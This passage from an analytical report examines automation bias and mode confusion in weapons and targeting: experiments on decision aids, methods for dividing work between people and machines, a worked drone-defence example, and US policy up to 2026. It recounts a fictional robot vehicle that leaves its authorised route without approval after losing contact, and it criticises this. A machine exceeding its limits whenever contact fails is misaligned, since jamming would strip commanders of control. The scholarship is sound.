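A study of aircraft icing by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, cited by Cummings and Guerlain, points the other way. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was accurate and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that, unless the aid is perfectly reliable, designers should show pilots the state of the aircraft rather than tell them what to do. The two results are compatible if the displayed information is right. A pilot with accurate readings can work out the correct response without a recommendation, but a planner with an outdated record can't.

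### Nuclear operators and the dispute over laboratory results

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Of the other four, three used experts in realistic simulations and one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. The Air Force experiment was the only one in which ordinary performance got worse as automation increased. The meta-analysts found no sign that the participants' experience changed the trade-off, though four experiments are too few for much confidence.

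In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. Crews ran tests on the plant's pressure relief system without software help and with three increasing degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, they coped no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

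Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested something else. The valve belonged to the plant, while the software that helped the crew kept working. One would expect a working aid to help people deal with a broken valve, and the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails or gives wrong instructions. They also objected that:

- the awareness test asked which readings mattered, not what the readings were at that moment;
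- nobody measured ordinary performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance under failure;
- there may have been too few crews, eight in each group, to detect a difference;
- the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them out of the loop.

Wickens and his co-authors were defending their own work, but their first objection is convincing, and it helps show which situations each result covers. A working Patriot battery that faces an unusual attack resembles the nuclear test, and more automation may well help its crew. If the battery's computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the situation is closer to the failures in the meta-analysis, but a crew in the middle of an engagement can't easily tell which situation it is in.

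Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubt that anyone can predict performance in them from experimental data. If they are right, designers should be wary of choosing a command post's level of automation from experiments on students. Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is still open for real workplaces and want more studies like the nuclear one. Neither side's evidence includes a comparable military study, so an armed force that wants an answer for its own crews would have to run one with them.

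### Control that shifts with workload

Some researchers have proposed changing the division of work as the operator's situation changes. According to *What to Automate* (2013), many of automation's harmful effects come from fixing its type and level in advance, at the design stage. The level can instead be changed during use, either by the system (adaptive automation) or by the operator (adaptable automation).

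Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list the possible triggers for an adaptive system: events in the outside world, the operator's performance, signals from the operator's body, a model that predicts when the operator will struggle, or a mixture of these. With an event trigger, an aircraft might switch on all its defences when a weapon suddenly appears. This kind of trigger is simple and commanders can tie it to their plans, but someone has to foresee the event, and it doesn't take into account whether the pilot needs help.

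Parasuraman and colleagues tested a trigger based on performance. Sixteen young adults each played a soldier supervising one drone and one ground robot in five-minute missions. They had six seconds to identify each of the drone's 20 targets, had to tell the robot what to do at seven stops, and had to answer to their radio call sign. They also had to press a key whenever a symbol on the map moved, which happened eight times per mission.

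In some missions an aid took over target identification at the halfway point. In others it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the moves so far. In the rest, the participant had no aid.

| | No aid | Aid in every mission | Aid only after poor performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
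| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Parasuraman and colleagues took the last column as evidence for adaptive automation. Its advantage over the fixed aid was statistically significant on every measure except the questions. But the threshold was so hard to meet that the aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment and for the same task as in the fixed condition.

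Even if participants had noticed every move in the four missions without the aid and none in the matching missions with the fixed aid, that would account for only about six of the 15 percentage points between the two conditions. Most of the advantage must have another cause, possibly chance in a small group. The experiment is good evidence that people notice more when the aid takes over one task, but weak evidence that adapting the aid to the person adds anything.

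Other results on adaptive automation are mixed. In another experiment, people looked for threats while automation helped with the driving, and the researchers adjusted the level of automation to match the demands of the task. Workload rose and performance fell. The driving automation also seemed to disengage people from the task.

None of this settles whether adaptive control adds mode confusion. Parasuraman and colleagues did not measure mode confusion, and their design made it unlikely. A voice and an on-screen message announced the aid, which switched on at most once per mission and stayed on until the end. Participants also knew throughout that identification was the only task the machine might take over. A real adaptive system would presumably hand the work back when the operator recovered, possibly several times in one watch.

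The system shifts control when the operator is performing badly, which is also when he is least likely to notice the shift. In a preliminary experiment without any aid, Parasuraman and colleagues found that another 16 people noticed 35% of the moves on the map under ordinary conditions, but only 13% when a status bar flashed elsewhere on the screen at the same time. An operator who misses a moving enemy unit could also miss a small label changing from "manual" to "automatic".

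On the McCain, the confusion began when the captain divided the controls to reduce his helmsman's workload. An adaptive system might avoid the mistake of transferring the wrong control, but it would not by itself ensure that everyone knew who controlled what.

If the operator changed the automation level himself, at least one person would know it had changed. But he would have to make another decision at his busiest moment, and he could still overlook a hidden setting, as the Predator pilot did after choosing to change consoles. A useful experiment would switch an aid on and off several times, with and without a spoken announcement, and count how often people acted on a wrong belief about whether they or the machine was doing the task. Without that count, a lower workload rating isn't enough evidence that adaptive control is safe for weapons.

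### Showing the machine's reasoning

Designers can also change what the operator sees without changing who decides. Mercado and colleagues (2016) studied this with a software agent that helped a person direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, the agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative, and the person chose between them. The agent preferred the wrong plan in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

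Each participant worked with three versions of the display. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added the agent's predictions and how uncertain they were. Performance and trust rose as the display showed more. Decision time and workload did not increase, although earlier studies had found that transparency increased both.

The agent, like the missile software in Cummings and Guerlain's test, failed because it lacked information that the operator had. Transparency is well suited to this kind of error. An operator who has just heard that a road is blocked can spot the mistake if the display shows that the plan depends on that road. Transparency would help less with an error that the machine and the operator share. A display explaining why Maven recommended the Minab site might have stated that the building was a Revolutionary Guard facility,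 which everyone already believed. To expose the error, it would have needed to show how old the record was and whether any other source disagreed.

The agent was also wrong 37.5% of the time, so participants had good reason to read its explanations. People who use an aid that is wrong once in a hundred suggestions may stop reading its explanations, for the same reason that they stop checking its suggestions. Mercado's experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of nearly perfect advice.

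Evidence from newer AI also gives little support for simply putting a person beside the machine. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures people without describing what the human does. They ran no experiment but rely on a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance on decision tasks and improved it on creative ones. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the AI was no better than the person, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

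Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes does not follow from the comparison. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 90%, and the two together 85%. If the AI improves to 95% and the pair to 87%, the gap between the pair and the AI grows from five points to eight, but the pair makes fewer mistakes than before.

In targeting, if the AI is better on average, a trial that scores only average accuracy will favour removing the person, even if he catches rare errors that would kill many civilians. A trial meant to decide who should approve attacks would therefore have to score cases where such errors could occur separately, and include enough of them to compare the person with the machine.

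## Methods for dividing an attack between people and machines

Before anyone can run a trial of who should approve attacks, someone has to propose a division of work to test. Engineers have had a method for this since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. He and nine co-authors listed what people did better than the machines of the day, and what the machines did better:

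| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant facts | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
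| Inductive reasoning, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

If Fitts's list is applied literally to an attack, the machine does the tracking and calculations and fires, while the person identifies the target and judges whether the attack would be lawful. Parts of the list are now out of date, since computers recognise faces better than people in some conditions. Fitts's team expected this and wrote that they could not foresee what machines would be built to do.

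The list is still influential. *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that most allocation methods mainly compare the abilities of people and machines, and treat cost, regulation and workers' safety as secondary. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) finds the same reasoning in British and American military thinking.

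De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the Fitts list as a theory that predicts which functions designers will automate, not as a guide to which ones they should. It predicts this fairly well, but that is not evidence that the resulting systems are safe. Patriot fitted the list, since software did the tracking and calculation and people kept the judgment, but its crews had no good basis for judging. Fitts later called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

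The rest of the 1951 report has held up better. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when they break down. It noted that a controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand. It also recommended considering the reverse, with machines monitoring people and stopping them from making dangerous mistakes. A weapon could do this by asking for a second confirmation before firing at an aircraft that is climbing inside a commercial airway. On the Vincennes, that might have drawn attention to the aircraft's altitude, but the crew might have dismissed the warning because Iranian warplanes also used the airways.

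### Five requirements for a sound allocation

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, did not look for the best division of work. They reviewed past failures and derived five requirements that any division should meet:

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it receives.
2. Each can perform all its functions together, under realistic conditions.
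3. The team can coordinate the work with reasonable effort.
4. The division suits the pace and changes of the work.
5. Designers choose the division deliberately, and early.

Two years later, Canellas and Haga applied this approach to autonomous weapons in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. States had been asking how much human control makes such a weapon lawful. Canellas and Haga answered that it is whatever amount enables each member of the team, human or machine, to do its tasks with a reasonable workload in the conditions at hand. This turns a vague legal phrase into a standard engineers can test. The law still has to settle which tasks must stay with a person, because a machine that could reliably do everything would also meet the standard.

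The requirement that everyone can perform each of their functions bears most directly on automation bias. Feigh and Pritchett distinguish authority, meaning who carries out a function, from responsibility, meaning who answers for the result. Designers often give the authority to a machine and leave the responsibility with a person. If that person can't tell whether the machine is right, he has to rely on it, and will probably trust it too much or too little. Investigators then call the result human error, although the allocation caused it. Canellas and Haga use these mismatches to find gaps in accountability before a weapon enters service.

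Whoever is responsible for a function therefore needs the authority, information and time to perform it. The lieutenant who fired on the Tornado had the authority and about a minute, but nobody had told her that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile. A reviewer of the Minab target could presumably have objected to it, but the database contained the wrong label. Training either of them to be more sceptical would not have given them the missing information.

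A person who can do each task separately may still fail when the tasks arrive together. Feigh and Pritchett observe that automation usually reduces average workload but creates spikes. For example, when an air traffic controller orders a new route, the crew must reprogram the computer, answer the controller and find new charts at once. Pilots have reported feeling forced to accept the machine's decision in emergencies because they had no time to reason through the problem. Cutting workload reduces this form of automation bias and gives people time to notice a change of mode. Feigh and Pritchett recommend giving each person functions that draw on the same information. The senior air defence officer on the Vincennes had a less coherent job, handling radio reports while he was meant to be checking an aircraft's identity.

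Mode confusion depends more on coordination. Dividing work creates new tasks, such as handing over control, reporting a change and waiting for someone else to finish. A machine usually cannot detect that its operator is busy, so it interrupts at bad moments. One remedy is a playbook, a small set of divisions that the team has practised and can call by name. The McCain's captain split the helm and the throttles with an order that nobody had discussed beforehand. If the crew had practised a "split controls" play, calling it would have told both sailors which control was being transferred and which was staying. But a crew can also be wrong about which play is running, so a playbook still needs a clear display and a spoken acknowledgement.

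Changes in the work or its pace can also reveal links between functions that look separate on paper. If a pilot controls an airliner's pitch by hand while the automatic throttle controls its speed, a change in thrust also moves the nose, and the pilot has to correct for it. Readying the launchers and choosing the engagement mode were similarly linked on Patriot, but the link became apparent only when a battery fired. Feigh and Pritchett warn that shifting functions during the work makes it less predictable for the person, while too rigid an allocation leads people to work around it, and they leave designers to find the balance.

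The last requirement affects both errors indirectly. Once engineers have built the hardware and the screens, redividing the work may cost too much, so organisations try to fix a design problem with procedures and training.

Feigh and Pritchett based all five requirements on earlier research and argument and did not test whether teams that meet them make fewer errors. Some of the experiments on workload and degrees of automation support parts of the list. *Modeling human-automation function allocation*, a companion paper, uses computer models because many problems appear only in a detailed simulation or in real operations.

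### Levels of control over weapons

Other schemes were written for weapons from the start. One, by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, classifies weapons by what the operator does. In Bode's summary of his work, an operator in the loop either considers a specific target before starting an attack or chooses from a list of targets. Sharkey's other two categories, on the loop and off the loop, match the usual definitions.

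An officer who considers a target and one who chooses from a list of targets both count as "in the loop". The first officer needs a reason to attack the target, but the second may compare the entries without asking whether any of them should be attacked, which makes a commission error easier.

Bode objects that a person at the end of the process may be there for show, and that attention to the final step distracts from earlier ones such as preparing the data. The Minab case supports her argument, since the decisive failure there was an old record. She prefers to ask how far people remain able to choose and act over a system's whole life, from research to retirement. Her question covers more of the causes, but a designer would still have to decide who does what at each stage.

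*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three forms of human control proposed in a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross. People can limit the weapon itself (for example, the types of target it may attack), limit where it operates, and supervise it and intervene during use. Limits on targets and places apply even if the operator is tired or looking elsewhere, so they protect against omission errors in a way that supervision can't. Supervision is still necessary when something changes that the planners did not expect.

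Puscas writes that supervision works only if the operator can see what the system is doing, understand how it will behave, and influence it. With more autonomous functions, the display should also show the current mode and the limits of the automation, and help the operator switch to manual control. Puscas cites research on cars that found a danger between partial and high automation, where drivers crashed because they thought the car was doing more than it was. Weapon designers could reduce a similar danger by avoiding modes that look alike but leave different work to the operator.

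She also reports proposals for keeping supervisors alert, such as having them search for particular objects or sending them messages to check the system's status. Skitka's students ignored a prompt to verify, so messages alone seem unlikely to help much. A search is more promising because the operator has to find something.

Supervision fails if an enemy cuts the link to the machine. *Meaningful Human Command* therefore argues that commanders should treat a machine somewhat as they treat a subordinate. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which the commander sets out the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to the people carrying out the order. The machine would work in the same way within limits that engineers had tested and certified beforehand.

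They illustrate this with a fictional rescue. A robot vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital, and the commander chooses one of three routes. He orders it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, and reports this. Then it meets a fallen tree and finds that the detour would add 7%. Its message to the commander does not get through at first, so it takes the detour without waiting for a reply. He receives the message partway through the detour and approves the change of route.

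The paper presents this as the initiative one would want from a human subordinate. It may well be right for a rescue, where waiting could kill the patient, but it would set a dangerous precedent for attacks. If a machine may exceed its limits whenever it cannot ask permission, an enemy can remove those limits by jamming the radio. A weapon that loses contact should therefore not fire outside its limits, whatever its mission.

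The story also contains a risk of mode confusion. When the message failed, the vehicle gave itself more freedom, and the commander could not know this until contact returned. The proposal relieves him of constant monitoring, which removes many chances for an omission error. But he now has to trust the certification, and if he overestimates what the tests covered, he makes his mistake before the mission begins. The comparison with a subordinate also has limits. The authors accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and Feigh and Pritchett add that automation has no sense of responsibility and does not worry about consequences.

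### A base attacked by drones

An invented example shows how these methods fit together. A radar detects a drone 3 km from a military base, flying straight towards it at 50 metres per second. It will arrive in 60 seconds. The example also assumes the following:

- Software needs 10 seconds to track the drone, suggest what it is and point a camera at it.
- An officer needs 20 seconds to look at the picture, check the list of friendly flights and decide.
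- An interceptor leaves its launcher three seconds after approval and flies at 250 metres per second.
- To protect the base, the interceptor must hit the drone at least 500 metres away.

The drone will be 500 metres away after 50 seconds. The interceptor takes three seconds to launch and two to fly that far, so the officer must approve by second 45. The software finishes its work at second 10, so the officer has 35 seconds to do a 20-second check.

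With one drone, management by consent works. The officer approves at second 30, and the interceptor meets the drone about 1,100 metres from the base. If it misses, there is time for another shot, provided the approval covers the drone and not just one interceptor. The officer can also abort the interceptor during its 4.5-second flight, which is long enough to react to a shout that the drone is friendly but not to reconsider the evidence. The officer has the authority, information and time to make the decision, so the rule about responsibility is met.

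Now ten drones arrive together. The officer approves the first shot at second 30 and would finish checking a second drone at second 50, five seconds too late. With these numbers, one officer cannot approve every shot in time if two or more drones arrive together. The table shows how many simultaneous drones the officer could handle if one condition changed.

| Situation | Drones one officer can approve in time |
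|---|---|
| Detection at 3 km, 20 seconds per check | 1 |
| 10 seconds per check | 3 |
| 3.5 seconds per check | 10 |
| Detection at 6 km, 20 seconds per check | 4 |
| Detection at 11.25 km, 20 seconds per check | 10 |

A check of 3.5 seconds would formally keep a human in the loop, but the officer could do little more than read the software's label and agree with it. Ten officers could check one drone each, if the base had that many and they could divide up the tracks without missing any. A longer-range radar would solve the problem where the terrain allows it. The spacing of the drones matters more than their number, since one officer could approve shots at all ten if they came 19 seconds apart, but an attacker who knew this would send them together.

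The officer could instead spend his 20 seconds checking whether any friendly or civilian aircraft was in that part of the sky, and then approve all ten tracks at once. If the base can launch one interceptor a second, the last one leaves at second 42, in time to hit its drone with only six seconds to spare. This keeps a human decision close to the moment of firing, but the officer no longer examines each target, so a civilian drone flying among the attackers could be shot down with them.

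If even that is too slow, because the drones come from several directions or the radar detects them later, the decision has to move to before the attack. The commander permits automatic fire in advance, with limits such as these:

- Area: one approach to the base, over open ground and closed to friendly aircraft.
- Time: ten minutes, after which the launcher again waits for approval of each shot.
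- Target type: objects the size of a small drone, flying towards the base at 40 to 60 metres per second, and never an aircraft with people on board.

The work is then divided as follows.

| Function | One drone | Ten drones together |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar and software | Radar and software |
| Identification | Software suggests, officer checks | Software, within the permitted target type |
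| Legal judgment | Officer, about this drone | Commander, about the area, period and target type |
| Approval | Officer, for each drone | Commander, by permitting automatic fire |
| Firing | Launcher, after approval | Launcher, automatically |
| Abort | Officer, until impact | Officer, for one track or all of them |

To make the legal judgment, the commander now has to forecast whether anything civilian or friendly could match the description in that place during the next ten minutes. Suppose that two harmless drones an hour cross the area, perhaps flown by farmers or journalists, and that the software wrongly treats one in 20 of them as an attacker. If automatic fire stayed on all day, the base would shoot down an average of 2.4 harmless drones. If it is on for ten minutes, the average is about 0.017, or one for every 60 times the commander permits it. Halving the area would halve the risk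 if the harmless drones were spread evenly. But a commander who renewed the permission every ten minutes all day would be back to 2.4, so each renewal should require a justification.

The officer can still stop the firing, but this gives limited protection. Puscas reports that Patriot operators in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer. The base could give its officer longer by delaying the launches. The last interceptor must leave by second 48, so the first must leave by second 39. Since a launch takes three seconds, the launcher must start by second 36, which gives the officer 26 seconds after the software identifies the drones. He could check one drone properly in that time, but not ten, and the delay would rule out a second shot at any drone that an interceptor missed. His abort is most useful as a single control that stops everything, for instance when he hears that a medical helicopter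 has taken off.

The software could also send doubtful cases to the operator. If nine tracks match the permitted target type and the tenth is flying slowly and sideways, he has 35 seconds to examine that one. Puscas describes research on a similar principle, in which people make the riskiest and most morally important decisions and machines make the rest. The weakness of sending only doubtful cases is that the software decides which ones are doubtful. The Tornado matched the Patriot computer's criteria for a missile, so such a filter would not have sent it to anyone.

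The plan now has two modes, approval of each shot and automatic fire, which creates an opportunity for mode confusion. If the permission for automatic fire expires during a raid, the launcher will wait for approvals that the crew does not know it has to give. A warning a minute before the permission expires would help, as would a distinct sound while automatic fire is on. The abort control has to cancel the permission as well as stop the interceptors. If it only paused the launcher, automatic fire would remain set, and the next person to ready the launcher could fire without meaning to, as probably happened to the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18.

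### Objections to a fixed division

Some researchers reject the idea of dividing tasks between people and machines. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that methods like Fitts's rest on the false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Dekker later wrote that using a computer's strength "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often unexpected ones, rather than replacing a human weakness. He and Woods advised designers to ask how automation can coordinate with people as a good team member would, instead of asking who does what.

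The drone example illustrates this. Suppose the base uses automatic fire all summer, and its officers hardly ever identify a drone themselves. Because the plan gives them so little practice, their check might slow from 20 seconds to 36. The window is 35 seconds, so an officer would now be too late even for a single drone, although nobody had changed the software, the launcher or the division of work.

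Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design for teams of people and robots. According to Puscas, it assumes that both work on the same task at the same time, so the designer should begin with how they depend on each other. The officer and the software would then share the job of identifying the drones. If the officer heard that a helicopter was on its way, he could draw its route on the map, and the software would stop treating anything on that route as a target. The software would mark the tracks that its camera could not see clearly. This addresses automation bias better than assigning each function to one or the other, because each supplies information that the other lacks. Johnson also told Puscas that a system whose crew cannot override it is "fully autonomous by neglect", however the designers divided the work.

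De Winter and Dodou reply that the critics misread Fitts, whose list gave a central place to abilities he thought machines lacked, such as improvisation and judgment. They also argue that theories of cooperation are hard to test and do not tell a designer whether to automate a given function. They cite Gavan Lintern's view that researchers who gave up on allocating functions could not expect engineers to take them seriously, and Thomas Sheridan's view that nobody had yet defined cooperation between people and machines in usable terms.

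Another reason to keep asking who does what with weapons is that somebody has to answer for a wrongful attack. That is difficult if the officer and the software identified the target together and nobody had the final decision. Puscas similarly says that calling a machine a "teammate" does not give it legal responsibility. The two approaches can be combined if the software and the officer share information freely while a named person remains responsible for each approval or permission.

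Dekker and Woods are still right that no division of work stays sound by itself. Feigh and Pritchett's requirements can allow for this if the people who run the system keep testing the division against them after the system enters service. At the imaginary base, that would mean timing the officers' checks every few months, with some friendly drones among the targets. If the average check took longer than 35 seconds, the base would need more practice, a longer-range radar or a different plan before the next raid.

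## United States rules on human judgment in weapons and targeting

Since 2012, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required designers of weapons that find or engage targets with some autonomy to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023 but kept that phrase. Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, led the working group that drafted the 2012 version (Scharre 2023).

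The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A weapon under management by consent is therefore semi-autonomous, while one under management by exception is autonomous.

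In the example of the imaginary base attacked by ten drones, the launcher is semi-autonomous if the officer approves the drones as targets, either one by one or all ten together, because a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a group that an operator can select. The launcher is autonomous if the commander permits automatic fire for ten minutes at anything resembling a small attacking drone, because a type of target does not count as such a group.

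The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that work without one. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites it for the principle that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

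### The senior review

Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

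Before development, reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the plan for using the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or will stop or ask the operator for input. Before fielding, they need a completed legal review, a way to monitor changes in the weapon's data or surroundings that could make it fail, and evidence that the interface and training allow operators to exercise judgment.

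Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if their targets are objects and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, with the same limit on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

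The automatic fire at the imaginary base would be exempt. A system like Patriot, in the automatic mode that killed Lieutenant White, would probably be exempt too, since it defended against missiles under an operator's supervision. The exemption makes sense for weapons that must act in seconds, but it removes the extra scrutiny where operators have the least time to notice an error. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on testing, interfaces, training and legal review.

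The original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not start selecting new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version does not state this rule. The practical difference may be small, because under either version a weapon designed to select new targets by itself would count as autonomous and normally need senior review. But the 2012 rule made designers plan explicitly for jamming, which is when an enemy is most likely to test the limits placed on a machine.

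The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The revision dropped that exception, although another paragraph still requires each service to have its weapons reviewed for compliance with the law.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the senior review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through it.

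### Provisions that bear on the two errors

The directive names neither automation bias nor mode confusion, though its definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. Several of its duties address one or the other:

| Duty | Error | Patriot fault in 2003 that it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Make the interface readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's | Mode confusion | The tactical director probably did not realise that the system would fire by itself |
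| Give transparent feedback on the system's status | Mode confusion | Automatic mode had no visible effect while the launchers were on standby |
| Provide clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Mode confusion | Readying the launchers also allowed them to fire |
| Train operators and commanders in what the system can and cannot do | Automation bias | The Tornado crew did not know that the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile |
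| Use technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain | Automation bias | Crews could not tell that a track might come from interference between radars |

The example in the first row, about showing who does what, was new in 2023. It is the closest the directive comes to requiring that operators can see how control is divided. But a small label on a crowded screen might satisfy it, and so might a status display that operators overlook, as the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator did. The directive sets no limit on how often trained operators may be wrong about the mode.

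Its testing rules nearly supply one. When the software changes after the first operational trials, testers must look for new "operating states" and, if the Pentagon's director of operational testing orders it, examine how the system behaves in each. They do not have to ask operators which state they believe the system is in. Adding that question to a trial would take little effort and measure mode confusion directly.

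The directive's main protection against automation bias is its training requirement. Each service must certify its operators and periodically review the training. Skitka's experiment suggests that such training can reduce commission errors but may do little about omission errors. The directive also lets each service decide how much training is enough, although the Pentagon's testers judged the Army's standard for Patriot too low.

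### Software that only advises

The directive applies only to weapon systems. This includes software inside a weapon, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers functions such as identifying possible targets, bringing them to an operator's attention and ranking the ones selected. The directive therefore covers the program that classifies tracks in a Patriot battery, but it largely excludes a separate program that recommends a building to a planner, who then assigns a missile to it.

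The attack on the school at Minab could therefore have complied with the directive, because a person approved the target on Maven's list. The duty to use auditable data sources would have been useful there, but it applied to the weapon and its controls.

The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", and software that puts a building on a strike list comes close to doing that. The directive does not specify whether an officer who approves the software's suggestion in 20 seconds has selected the target or only agreed to the software's selection.

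Advisory software does fall under a 2021 Pentagon memo on "responsible AI", whose six tenets include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how closely projects follow the memo and published its findings on 14 October. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is not a department instruction.

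GAO surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including tools that identify targets automatically. Six reported risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying for targeting tools, because without monitoring nobody will learn how many wrong suggestions reviewers let through. The office that helps to teach the guidelines had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026. GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

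Witnesses at the September 2026 congressional hearing described the same gap in terms of harm to civilians. Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that funding had ended for a platform holding data on civilian harm, and that a senior steering committee on the subject had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians.

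### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how the US armed forces decide what to attack, so it covers the planning that the directive leaves out. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision is unclassified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg obtained the revised text, and this account relies on its report, as republished by NDTV.

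A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with people initiating actions. It predicts a shift to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

If "actions" includes attacks, this changes the allocation from management by consent to management by exception. On the ten-point scale, an attack would move from level 5 or below to level 6 or 7. The passages Bloomberg quoted don't show which actions are meant. Software that starts a search by pointing a drone's camera at a suspicious truck can waste the drone's time, but software that starts a strike can kill the driver. A doctrine that let software start searches but still required human approval for strikes would save time at little risk. The chapter is a forecast, and Bloomberg did not report that it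 authorises anyone to use such systems now.

The revision also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. The first warning addresses AI used without human oversight, but automation bias is a failure by the person overseeing the system, and at Minab people had oversight of the target list. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

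Another passage suggests that AI could quickly compare target data from several platforms to confirm it. This would help only if the platforms had observed the target independently. The Patriot radars that agreed on a false missile track probably had not made independent observations.

A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames, and named the AI chapter and the added material on civilian harm as key updates. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is in the present tense, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about future systems, but it leaves open whether the Pentagon intends to keep a human in the loop once those systems exist. It is also hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot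 and Aegis, unless the Pentagon does not count their older software as AI.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Two months after the doctrine, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an update and required him to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

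The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and no revised directive appears to have become public. On 16 September Oliverio still described the 2023 version as the policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Withholding it would break with practice, since the Pentagon cleared both earlier versions for public release. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, so some of the new rules may be secret.

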